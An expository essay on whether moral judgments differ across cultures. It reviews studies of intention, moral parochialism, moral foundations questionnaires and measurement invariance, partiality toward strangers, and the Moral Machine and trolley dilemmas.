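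Sperber's suspicion cannot be the whole explanation, because Yasawans did use the scale to distinguish self-defence from an unprovoked attack. But a harsh rating can express more than one thing. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. These people understand the role of intention perfectly well, even in cases of incest, although an outsider might conclude that intentions do not matter to them. They are thinking about both whether the couple are to blame and what would become of society if such things happened. They could not answer these two questions separately on a single five-point scale.

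### Wrongs long ago and far away

Turiel's account of morality also implies that people judge a serious wrong the same way whenever and wherever it happens, whatever the local authorities say. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, predicted that people would care less about distant wrongs, because the benefits of condemning others, such as a good reputation, are mainly local. They read seven stories to 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies, including Yasawa. Each story described a man who did something wrong: he stole from a stranger, beat his wife without provocation, hit a friend, cheated a customer, spread a false rumour, bribed a witness or committed rape. Participants rated each act, then rated it again supposing that an important local person had said it was not bad, that it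 had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

At first, an average of about 95% of participants rated each act bad or extremely bad. Distance in time or space made the ratings less severe in all seven societies, and an authority's approval did so in four. Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments a great deal, Californians less, and Yasawans only a little.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, recalculated the results to show how many answers had changed. Depending on the society and the question, 77% to 98% of the answers that had condemned an act still condemned it, and 56% to 83% were no milder than before. They concluded that most people treat unjust harm as wrong everywhere. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only that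 condemnation would tend to weaken, not that people would come to approve of distant wrongs. By their count, when an authority approved of the act, over four times as many participants became milder as became harsher, and when the act was far away, over eleven times as many did. Piazza and Sousa had found a smaller imbalance, with 16% milder and 10% harsher, but only among answers that still condemned the act.

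The two sides disagree more about evolution than about what participants said. Moral functionalism depends more on the verdict than on its severity, since most clauses state that something is wrong, not how wrong it is. Piazza and Sousa's figures are therefore more useful here. They are also evidence about what moral claims mean. If people in some society used "wrong" to mean "against the rules of the place where it happens", an authority's approval should often change their verdict. But in every society, at least 86% of the condemning answers stayed the same when an authority approved. The question about distant societies is a weaker test, because participants may have assumed that people there also disapprove of theft.

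The softening itself seems real. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeated six of the stories with 121 people in Seoul and Los Angeles in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*. They used a nine-point scale, on which 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad. When the acts happened far away, the average rating rose from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul and from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles. Koreans made somewhat more allowance for distance, but on average people in both cities still judged the acts clearly bad.

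### A warning from a story about a Buick

The best-known claim that intuitions differ between cultures, which concerned knowledge rather than morality, turned out to be much less secure. Participants read about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks that she drives an American car. He does not realize that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Participants had to say whether Bob knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used such cases in 1963 to argue that a true belief held for good reasons is not always knowledge.

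In their critique of Jackson, Stich and Weinberg reported that 74% of participants from a European cultural background answered that Bob "only believes", while 57% of those from an East Asian background and 61% of those from an Indian or Pakistani background answered that he "really knows".

Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, pointed out that the figures came from one Gettier case and one pool of American undergraduates. Only two of the original researchers' eleven comparisons between groups had produced opposite majorities, and both were about Bob. When Nagel and her colleagues used the same story, most of their East and South Asian participants denied that Bob knew. John Turri found that people in India were about as likely as North Americans to deny knowledge in a Gettier case. Stich himself later co-authored a study in Brazil, India, Japan and the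 United States, which found Gettier cases that people in all four countries tended not to count as knowledge.

In 2019 Joshua Knobe, the philosopher who devised the story of the company chairman and the environment, argued more generally that experiments had shown philosophical intuitions to be surprisingly stable across demographic groups. He said many philosophers took the experiments to show almost the opposite. Stich and Edouard Machery replied that Knobe's account was badly misleading because the research contained many reports of demographic differences.

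How much moral judgment varies across societies depends partly on what counts as a difference. Nagel distinguishes between groups whose majorities disagree and groups whose majorities agree by different margins. Only disagreement between majorities raises the question of whose intuitions to trust. Such disagreement also matters more for the meaning of "wrong", and the answers about the family that ate its dog are a clear example of it. Most of the differences over intentions and distance are in how severely people judge.

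Stable judgments in other areas of philosophy also do not show that moral judgments are stable, so agreement about the Bob story is not evidence of agreement about the dog story. Even Knobe's chairman story is not quite a moral case, although morality affects the answers, because the question was about intention and a person could answer it without saying whether anything was wrong.

### Translation, unfamiliar stories and small samples

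Translation is a special difficulty for tests of moral functionalism. Haidt and colleagues had professionals translate the Portuguese script back into English and the English script into Portuguese, and judges compared the results with the originals. This is a good check on the sentences, but a translator choosing a Portuguese word for "wrong" has to assume that some Portuguese word has a similar enough role, which is part of what moral functionalists want to find out. Fessler and colleagues partly tested this assumption by asking how each act would affect the man's reputation as a good or bad person. In all seven societies, people who rated an act as worse also expected more damage to his reputation, so they probably did not take "bad" to mean merely "unfortunate".

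Even a perfectly translated story can also describe a situation that is unfamiliar to the people judging it. Sperber noted that the theft in Barrett's story happens between strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Yasawans also think it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers, so a Yasawan who gave the thief a mild rating might have been imagining a tourist's bag. The ratings would then differ between societies because people assumed different facts, and Yasawans could still hold the same principles about stealing from a neighbour as anyone else.

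Samples have mostly been small. If half of a sample of 30 people give a certain answer, the true share in the population they came from could easily be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. Barrett's study had 322 participants, but on average only about 16 people in each society judged the deliberate or motivated version of any one story.

Online panels make it easy to recruit larger samples, at least in countries where most people are online. For *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), 273 Americans and 301 Chinese people rated 24 violations in each of four kinds of relationship. The Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese 28, so differences between the samples could be generational rather than cultural. Another comparison of China and the United States, *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third-Party Punishment and Compensation* (2025), linked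 collectivist values to a greater readiness to punish offenders and compensate victims. This would be a difference in principles if only collectivists think that bystanders have a duty to step in, but they may instead give more weight to a duty that everyone accepts.

The results depend on which stories researchers choose, and recruiting more participants would not correct for that. Fessler and colleagues picked acts they expected nearly everyone to condemn, while Haidt and colleagues picked acts they expected people to disagree about. Both got the responses they expected. Researchers can't estimate from either result what proportion of folk morality two societies share, because they have no list of its clauses to sample from.

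## Moral foundations and other questionnaires

Questionnaires cover more topics than short stories because most questions take only seconds to answer. The best known comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004.

Haidt and Joseph thought that people everywhere are prepared to respond to a few basic moral concerns, which they called foundations, and that each culture builds its own rules on them. Their original five were care (protecting others from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Psychologists often call care and fairness "individualizing", because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding", because they hold groups together.

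Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Westerners have no such rule, but Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, trace it to a concern with purity that people everywhere can have. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) If they are right, folk moralities with very different rules could still share their most general principles.

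### How answers become scores

Jesse Graham and colleagues published the original questionnaire in 2011. It has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration is when deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reprints some of these considerations, including "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (care) and "Whether or not someone did something disgusting" (purity). Another, whether someone was good at maths, is used to identify people who are not paying attention. The other half ask how far the person agrees with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being".

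A foundation score is the total or the average of the six answers, so someone who answers 5, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 3 to the care questions has a total of 24 and an average of 4. Totals on the Norwegian version range from 6 to 36. According to *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), 1,282 Norwegian adults scored five to seven points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness.

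The score measures how much importance people say they give to a theme, but not which acts they think violate it. Two people could both rate disgusting behaviour as extremely relevant, one thinking of incest and the other of eating a dog. They would have the same purity score but could disagree about every story in Haidt's 1993 study.

Few of the questions correspond neatly to clauses of folk morality. The statement about killing is an input clause. But another consideration on the list, whether someone "acted unfairly", already contains a moral word. A person who rates it as extremely relevant accepts something close to an internal clause, that unfair acts tend to be wrong. Almost anyone could accept that, whatever they think is unfair. To answer the relevance questions, people also have to describe how they make moral judgments, which they may not know because folk morality is largely implicit.

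### When two societies' scores are comparable

Suppose the second village averages 4 for purity and the first averages 3. A researcher cannot yet conclude that people in the second village care more about purity, because the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in both. The condition she needs is measurement invariance. To test for it, researchers treat each answer as the result of an underlying concern that they cannot observe directly:

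answer = intercept + loading × strength of concern + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the concern gets one unit stronger. The intercept is the average answer from people who do not have the concern at all. Researchers check for three kinds of sameness, in order.

The questionnaire has to have the same structure in both villages, meaning that answers to the same questions group together. If the elders of the second village make all its purity rules, each person there may care about purity exactly as much as about authority. The twelve questions about purity and authority would then measure one concern in the second village and two in the first, so the second village would have no separate purity score to compare.

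A question must have the same loading in both villages before the sizes of gaps between groups can be compared. Suppose the intercept is 1 in both villages, but the loading is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. As the concern rises from 0 to 4, the answer rises from 1 to 5 in the first village and only from 1 to 3 in the second. The same gap in concern between religious and irreligious villagers would look half as large in the second village.

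*Same intercepts.* Suppose the loading is 1 in both villages, but the intercept is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, perhaps because the question echoes a proverb that everyone in the second village likes. People whose concern has a strength of 2 would answer 3 in the first village and 4 in the second. The villages' averages would differ by a point even if people in both cared equally about purity.

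If the questionnaire passes all three checks, the researcher can compare the averages to see whether the villages agree. If it fails any of them, the villages may have different moral concerns, or the translation may just be bad.

### Conflicting tests of the original questionnaire

Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, tested a short version of the questionnaire on data from 30 societies. They found the same five factors in WEIRD and other societies, but the questions' loadings on those factors differed. The result supports the theory, as they concluded, but it does not justify comparing the societies' average scores.

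Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested the same short version in 27 countries, and it failed the first check. In each of the nine countries they tried first, the five-part model implied a correlation above 1 between two of the foundations, which is impossible. This usually means a model has more parts than the answers can support. Atari and colleagues criticize Doğruyol's team for sorting societies into only two groups, which could hide differences within each group. Iurino and Saucier surveyed students and gave everyone the questions in the same order, which may have made answers to neighbouring questions too similar.

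The results from Iran are easier to interpret because the researchers followed the questionnaire with interviews. *Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) compared Iranians with Americans, and the questionnaire failed all three checks. Some questions were hard to translate, such as one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural". In the interviews, Iranians described a set of values called *qeirat*, roughly a protective sense of honour, which the researchers proposed as an additional foundation in Iran. This is the clearest evidence from the questionnaire studies that a society can have a moral theme the standard list leaves out.

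### Splitting fairness in two

The original questionnaire had a different problem with fairness, which it measured with a single score. If two villagers harvest a field together and one does twice as much of the work, some people think it fair for each to take half the grain, while others think it fair for the harder worker to take two-thirds. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. In their revised questionnaire, a typical equality statement is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and a typical proportionality statement is that people who work harder should end up with more.

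Atari and colleagues tested candidate statements for their questionnaire in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then surveyed 3,902 adults online, about 200 in each of 19 other countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Peru, Russia and Japan. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described them. Nobody in the sample came from a small-scale society like those in Barrett's study of intentions.

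The two kinds of fairness, equality and merit, were largely separate. The correlation between them averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium, where people's views on the two were essentially unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Two societies with the same fairness score on the old questionnaire could therefore have had quite different ideas of what is fair.

The revised questionnaire also did much better on measurement invariance. The six-part structure fitted all 19 countries reasonably well and the loadings were nearly the same. The intercepts varied more. Atari and colleagues accepted a foundation if no more than 25% of its intercepts differed between countries:

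| Foundation | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Intercepts that differed | Variation that lies between countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 5% | 14% |
| Equality | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 22% | 10% |
| Proportionality | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 11% | 14% |
| Loyalty | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 25% | 18% |
| Authority | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17% | 17% |
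| Purity | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 40% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the averages and spreads that Atari and colleagues report for each country. Countries seem to differ most over purity, but purity is also the only foundation that failed the check on intercepts, so some of that difference may come from the questions. The worst question described the human body as a temple that houses something sacred. Japan's low scores on nearly everything seem more likely to reflect a reluctance to choose extreme answers than less concern for morality.

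Atari and colleagues then examined how the foundations were linked, counting two as linked if people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, after allowing for the remaining four. Earlier American data, from more than 260,000 visitors to a website, had shown two nearly separate clusters, one of care and fairness and one of the binding foundations. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had two, with care and equality apart from the rest, and in Peru equality and purity stood apart. Authority had the strongest links overall in 14 countries, loyalty in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco.

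These links only show which concerns tend to occur in the same people. Egyptians who value loyalty may also value care without believing that the two are related, so the links are not enough to establish internal clauses or to conclude that Moroccans and Belgians connect their moral words differently. With about 200 people per country, some of the weaker links could also be due to chance.

Recent tests of the revised questionnaire have mostly been favourable. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) found that a Spanish version worked well. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. According to a summary from TU Dortmund, where two of the researchers work, the results supported the six foundations but only weakly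 supported grouping them into individualizing and binding.

That grouping affects one apparently universal finding. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) compares three datasets, each covering 25 to 30 societies, and reports that on average people in every society relied more on the individualizing foundations than on the binding ones. But in all 19 countries in Atari's survey, equality scored lower than authority. Nearly everyone agrees that unfairness matters, but far fewer people agree that incomes should be equal. A society's ranking of moral concerns therefore depends a good deal on how researchers word the questions.

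### Asking about particular acts

In other surveys, people judge acts directly, which brings these surveys closer to the input clauses of folk morality. In the World Values Survey, people rate acts on a ten-point scale that ends at "always justifiable". In the round that began in 2017, people in 55 countries judged 19 matters, including divorce, euthanasia, political violence and cheating on taxes, according to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), which compares language models' answers with people's.

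The scale has two drawbacks for testing a shared theory. Someone who rates divorce at 4 might think it is always slightly wrong, or usually very wrong but sometimes fine, and these would be different clauses of the theory. Researchers also often reduce each country to its average. If half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country where everyone is undecided.

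In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 39 countries about eight topics, such as drinking alcohol and getting a divorce. Respondents could call each one morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or "not a moral issue". The last option separates two groups that most questionnaires combine. A person who thinks drinking is morally acceptable and a person who thinks it has nothing to do with morality can both drink with a clear conscience, but they disagree about what morality covers.

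### Dividing money between a friend and a stranger

Most moral codes let people favour their own family, though societies may differ in how much. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured this in *Universalism* by surveying 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local money, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a further question, the two recipients were a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

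In the simplest version of Cappelen and colleagues' model, the split shows how much weight people give to each person's welfare. Someone who gives $600 to a friend and $400 to a stranger cares one and a half times as much about the friend. The researchers scored each participant by the percentage they gave to the more distant recipient, so 50 means an equal split. They also asked half the sample to do what they thought was morally right. This changed the share that went to the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that many people who favour their friends think they ought to.

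National averages ran from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Countries differed less in whom people favoured. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured relatives most, and in 42 they favoured friends second most. This evidence fits a shared principle that is weighted differently across countries, since people nearly everywhere give strangers something and relatives more.

The survey is also evidence against the idea that societies lie on a single line from traditional to modern. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) scores how individualistic each society's morality is, from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Ethiopians had the least individualistic morality in that paper, but treated strangers most equally in this survey. In rich Western countries, people with college degrees gave more to strangers than their compatriots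 did, but in poorer countries they gave less. Haidt's finding that students in Brazil and Philadelphia had similar moral views may therefore not extend to questions about strangers.

### Differences within countries

Country explains only 8.4% of the variation in how people divided the money. It explains more of the variation in the moral foundations, from 10% for equality to 30% for purity, but most of the variation is still within countries. Cappelen and colleagues point out that some of this within-country variation is error, because people who misunderstand a question or answer carelessly add to it. Even so, two people from the same country will often differ more than the average Chinese and the average Ethiopian do.

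Religion can matter more than nationality. Muslims in Atari's survey averaged 3.94 for purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, and religious affiliation accounted for about 46% of the variation. This result and the class gap in Haidt's study both fit Jackson's view that moral communities need not match nations.

### Whether the themes are really common

Taken at face value, most of this evidence suggests that people in different societies share a set of moral themes but weigh them differently. The themes are too general to settle what "wrong" refers to. A very low weight is also hard to distinguish from none. Ireland's average for purity was below the middle of the scale, and some Irish people probably do not treat purity as a moral matter. They would differ from Egyptians in which themes they consider moral, not just in how much weight they give them.

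A more basic objection is that researchers chose the themes. People can rate only the statements they are given, so a society's most important moral concern will not appear in the results if nobody wrote a statement about it. Atari and colleagues added to this problem when they built their questionnaire. They began with 116 statements and kept 36, discarding some because they did not fit the intended foundation in at least one country. This was sensible for a questionnaire meant to work everywhere, but it also made the six foundations look more universal than a random selection of moral statements would have.

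Atari and colleagues reply that the theory's founders never claimed their list was complete. The founders wrote that there might be 74 foundations or only five, "but certainly more than one", and set out criteria that any new candidate has to meet. Candidates include honour, liberty and ownership, and a rival theory of morality as cooperation has a list of seven. The researchers also could not guarantee that the statements in their questionnaire would fit together in countries they had not yet studied. The original questionnaire's statements often did not, so the revised version's success in 19 new countries is evidence that its themes are widespread.

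This reply answers the charge that the results were inevitable, but it does not show how much of any society's morality the six themes cover. Researchers identified *qeirat* by asking Iranians to describe their values in their own words, and similar interviews in other countries might well add to the list.

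## The Moral Machine and trolley dilemmas across countries

In a sacrificial dilemma, some people will live only if someone kills others or lets them die. Respondents must therefore put one concern ahead of another, whereas on a questionnaire they can give every concern the top score. Dilemmas also take only seconds to answer and work well as an online game, which is how researchers have collected millions of answers.

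### How the Moral Machine works

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors see pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a dog and a cat. A full session has 13 scenarios.

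The crashes vary in nine features. The two groups may differ in species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness or social status. Each group may be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or against the lights. The ninth feature is whether the car has to swerve to spare a group. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

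To estimate the effect of one feature, they compared how often users spared characters who had it with how often users spared characters who did not. Suppose that users make 1,000 decisions between a young group and an old one. The website decides at random which group is in the car's path, so each is there about half the time:

| | Young group in the car's path | Old group in the car's path | Total |
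| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users spare the young | 350 | 395 | 745 |
| Users spare the old | 150 | 105 | 255 |

Users spared the young 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%, so the effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. (The table is invented, but 0.49 is the real worldwide figure.) In the same decisions, the car stayed on course in 150 + 395 = 545 cases and swerved in 455, so the effect of staying on course is 0.09. A general reluctance to swerve cannot inflate the effect of age, because it favors the young as often as the old.

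Very different populations could produce an effect of 0.49. About three-quarters of users might always spare the young while the rest always spare the old, so that a quarter of users follow the opposite rule from everyone else. The effect could also arise without anyone favoring the old, if about half of users always spare the young and the other half ignore age and decide by other features.

### Preferences that differ in size but rarely in direction

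Worldwide, users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and pedestrians, and for staying on course.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their sets of nine effects were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. Wording does not seem to explain the clusters, since they also appeared among users who looked only at the pictures.

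The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who were crossing legally. Some of the variation was related to national conditions. For example, users in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

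Nearly all of these differences are in how strongly countries hold a preference. In the country-by-country plots that Awad and colleagues published, every country favours sparing the young, the greater number, the law-abiding and people of higher status, so none reverses a clause such as "other things being equal, spare the young". The preference for sparing women comes closest to an exception, since users showed it in nearly all countries.

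Comparisons between countries can hide this agreement. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine results to test robots, and rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. A score of 0.5 means that a country's preference is halfway between these extremes, not that its people are indifferent. People in a country that scores 0 for sparing the young may still choose to spare them most of the time.

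Differences in the strength of a preference can still reverse the judgment about a particular crash. Awad and colleagues ask whether a car should swerve into one jaywalking teenager to spare its three elderly passengers. People in two countries could agree that youth and numbers both matter but give opposite answers because people in one country give more weight to youth.

Moral principles conflict in nearly every Moral Machine crash but less often in ordinary life, so the experiment probably makes moral judgments look more different across countries than they are.

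### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered an older set of dilemmas. A runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and visitors say what a man in blue should do. In the Switch case, he can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the car will stop only because it hits the one person on it. In the Footbridge case, he can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

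The death toll is the same in all three dilemmas, but the one death plays a different role. In Switch it is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge it is the means of saving them, and the man in blue has to use his own strength to cause it. Loop falls in between, because many people find it hard to decide whether the man in blue intends the death.

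Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 in each country. Averaged across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project in 19 countries had found the same order in most of them, but many of its samples were too small to reliably detect the gap between Switch and Loop.

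The gap between Switch and Loop was also about the same size in every country with a large sample. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied, most of all among the countries with the largest samples, which suggests that culture influences how people respond to Footbridge. Approval rates varied too, especially within Asia. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice someone, but those three countries are near the extremes of their regions, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West.

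Countries can rank the dilemmas in the same order and still reach opposite verdicts. If approval fell from 90% to 80% to 70% across three dilemmas in one country and from 40% to 30% to 20% in another, the order would be the same, but the majorities would disagree about every case. The real figures are less extreme. Average approval for Switch is high enough that majorities in most countries must have approved. For Footbridge, it is so close to half that majorities in different countries very probably disagreed.

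The order supports the idea that people in all 42 countries share a set of distinctions. They seem to care about something other than the number of deaths, such as whether one person's death is the means of saving others. Such a distinction is closer to an input clause than the moral themes in questionnaires are, because it connects a non-moral fact about an act with how acceptable the act is.

### Pushing and intending

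Footbridge involves both pushing someone and using his death as a means, while Switch involves neither, so the 42-country study cannot show which of the two people object to. In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tested these factors separately with American participants. They found that people objected more when the action required personal force, and that this effect was stronger when the death was the means of saving the others.

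*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into the same Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Each participant rated a sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable) in a trolley story and a similar story about a speedboat and drowning people.

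People in all three clusters found the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force. In the trolley story, personal force lowered the average rating by 0.59 points in the West, 0.85 in the East and 1.10 in the South. In a further analysis, people in every cluster also rated a sacrifice lower when the death was the means of saving the others.

The combined effect is much less certain. In the Western countries, personal force lowered ratings by 1.23 points more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. Bago and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable their data would be if the combined effect existed than if it did not, and they required a ratio above 10. The ratio was over 100 billion in the Western countries, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. In the speedboat story, only the Western countries had a ratio above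 10.

These results leave open whether people in the East show the combined effect, since a ratio of 0.6 is hardly evidence either way. As planned, Bago and colleagues excluded anyone who already knew such dilemmas, found the material confusing or failed an attention check, which removed about 81% of the participants. They needed 1,800 people in each cluster to test the combined effect and ended up with 323 in the East. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence for the effect among Eastern participants, but only in the trolley story. People in the Eastern countries were also about twice as likely as Westerners to find the material confusing, and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

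### Who was clicking

The Moral Machine's users found the website themselves, often because a friend had shared it, so they were not a random sample. Most were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. The trolley sample was similar. Of the roughly 20,000 people in it who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Haidt and his colleagues had warned that comparing only students exaggerates the agreement between countries, and much the same objection applies to these samples.

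When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American users to match the census for age, sex, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak effect concerning pedestrians and passengers. Among the 492,921 users who filled in a survey about themselves, no division by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for instance, still favoured sparing women, though slightly less than women did.

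These checks make the direction of the preferences more credible in countries where most people are online. But reweighting cannot represent people who never visited the site, because a 60-year-old farmer who plays an online game about driverless cars may not think like his neighbours.

Random samples are available for a few countries. Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö surveyed about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. In the Switch case, 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese would act, compared with 39% and 22% in Footbridge. Both countries therefore showed the usual pattern of more people being willing to act in Switch than in Footbridge. A majority in each would act in Switch, though only barely in China, and a minority in each would act in Footbridge. The American figure for Footbridge is well below the 51% average in the online study, so the website's young, educated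 users may be unusually willing to push.

Small-scale societies are almost entirely missing from the online data. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* describes a study by Michalina Marczak and colleagues in which Yali farmers were reluctant to divert the trolley. Some of them feared that the dead person's relatives would take revenge on whoever acted, or on his family or whole village. If that is why they refused, they may accept the same principle of saving more lives but expect the sacrifice to lead to more deaths. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, noted that a remote community in Nicaragua strongly endorsed the sacrifice. Small-scale societies therefore do not share a single morality, and two of them can differ from each other more than either differs from an industrial country.

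### When people can decline to choose

Researchers have used people's answers to the Moral Machine to build voting systems for self-driving cars and as a standard for judging language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). Both uses assume that the answers show what people think a car should do, but the dilemmas never let anyone answer that a person's sex or status should make no difference.

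Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people answer when they have that option. They surveyed over 2,300 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Half had to say which group a car should save, and their answers closely resembled those given on the Moral Machine website. This is further evidence that the website's unusual mix of users did not greatly distort the results, at least in those two countries.

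The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and most of them did. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The main exception was group size, where most people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

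Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had also run a second version, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. A narrow majority, 53.1%, now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law.

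In unpublished data from Awad and colleagues, users who had finished a session could set a slider to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians was the midpoint. For species, number, age and crossing legally, most settings leaned the same way as the answers to the dilemmas. The settings and answers clearly conflicted only on status, where users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

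However, each slider started where the website estimated that the user's own choices would put it, rather than at the midpoint, and this may have nudged people towards consistency. The two sides agree about more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want to save more lives and do not want a car's choices to depend on sex, fitness or status. They disagree mainly about age, and neither method settles that disagreement.

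The apparently near-universal preference for sparing women offers the most useful lesson for moral functionalism. If most people everywhere would rather ignore sex, then "spare women before men" is only what they choose when a game forces them to, not a clause of their folk morality. The clause they accept would be that sex should not count, which they had no way to express in the dilemmas. Bigman and Gray's evidence that people prefer to ignore sex comes from only two rich Western countries, but the slider responses suggest that this preference extends further.

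### From a click to a clause

People may also choose an act they think is wrong. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, review earlier experiments that asked participants both what they would do and how they judged the act. In one, 85% said they would act, but only 65.1% considered it permissible, averaged over the Switch and Footbridge cases. In another, 52.5% said they would act, although 65.7% considered it wrong. Choosing the sacrifice is therefore uncertain evidence that a person thinks it is right.

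Jiang and Harvey compared 94 English and 94 Chinese participants, who said how likely they were to act and estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. Their answers did not differ detectably when the people on the track would be injured and recover instead of dying, so the moral rule behind the answers may concern harming people in general, not just killing them.

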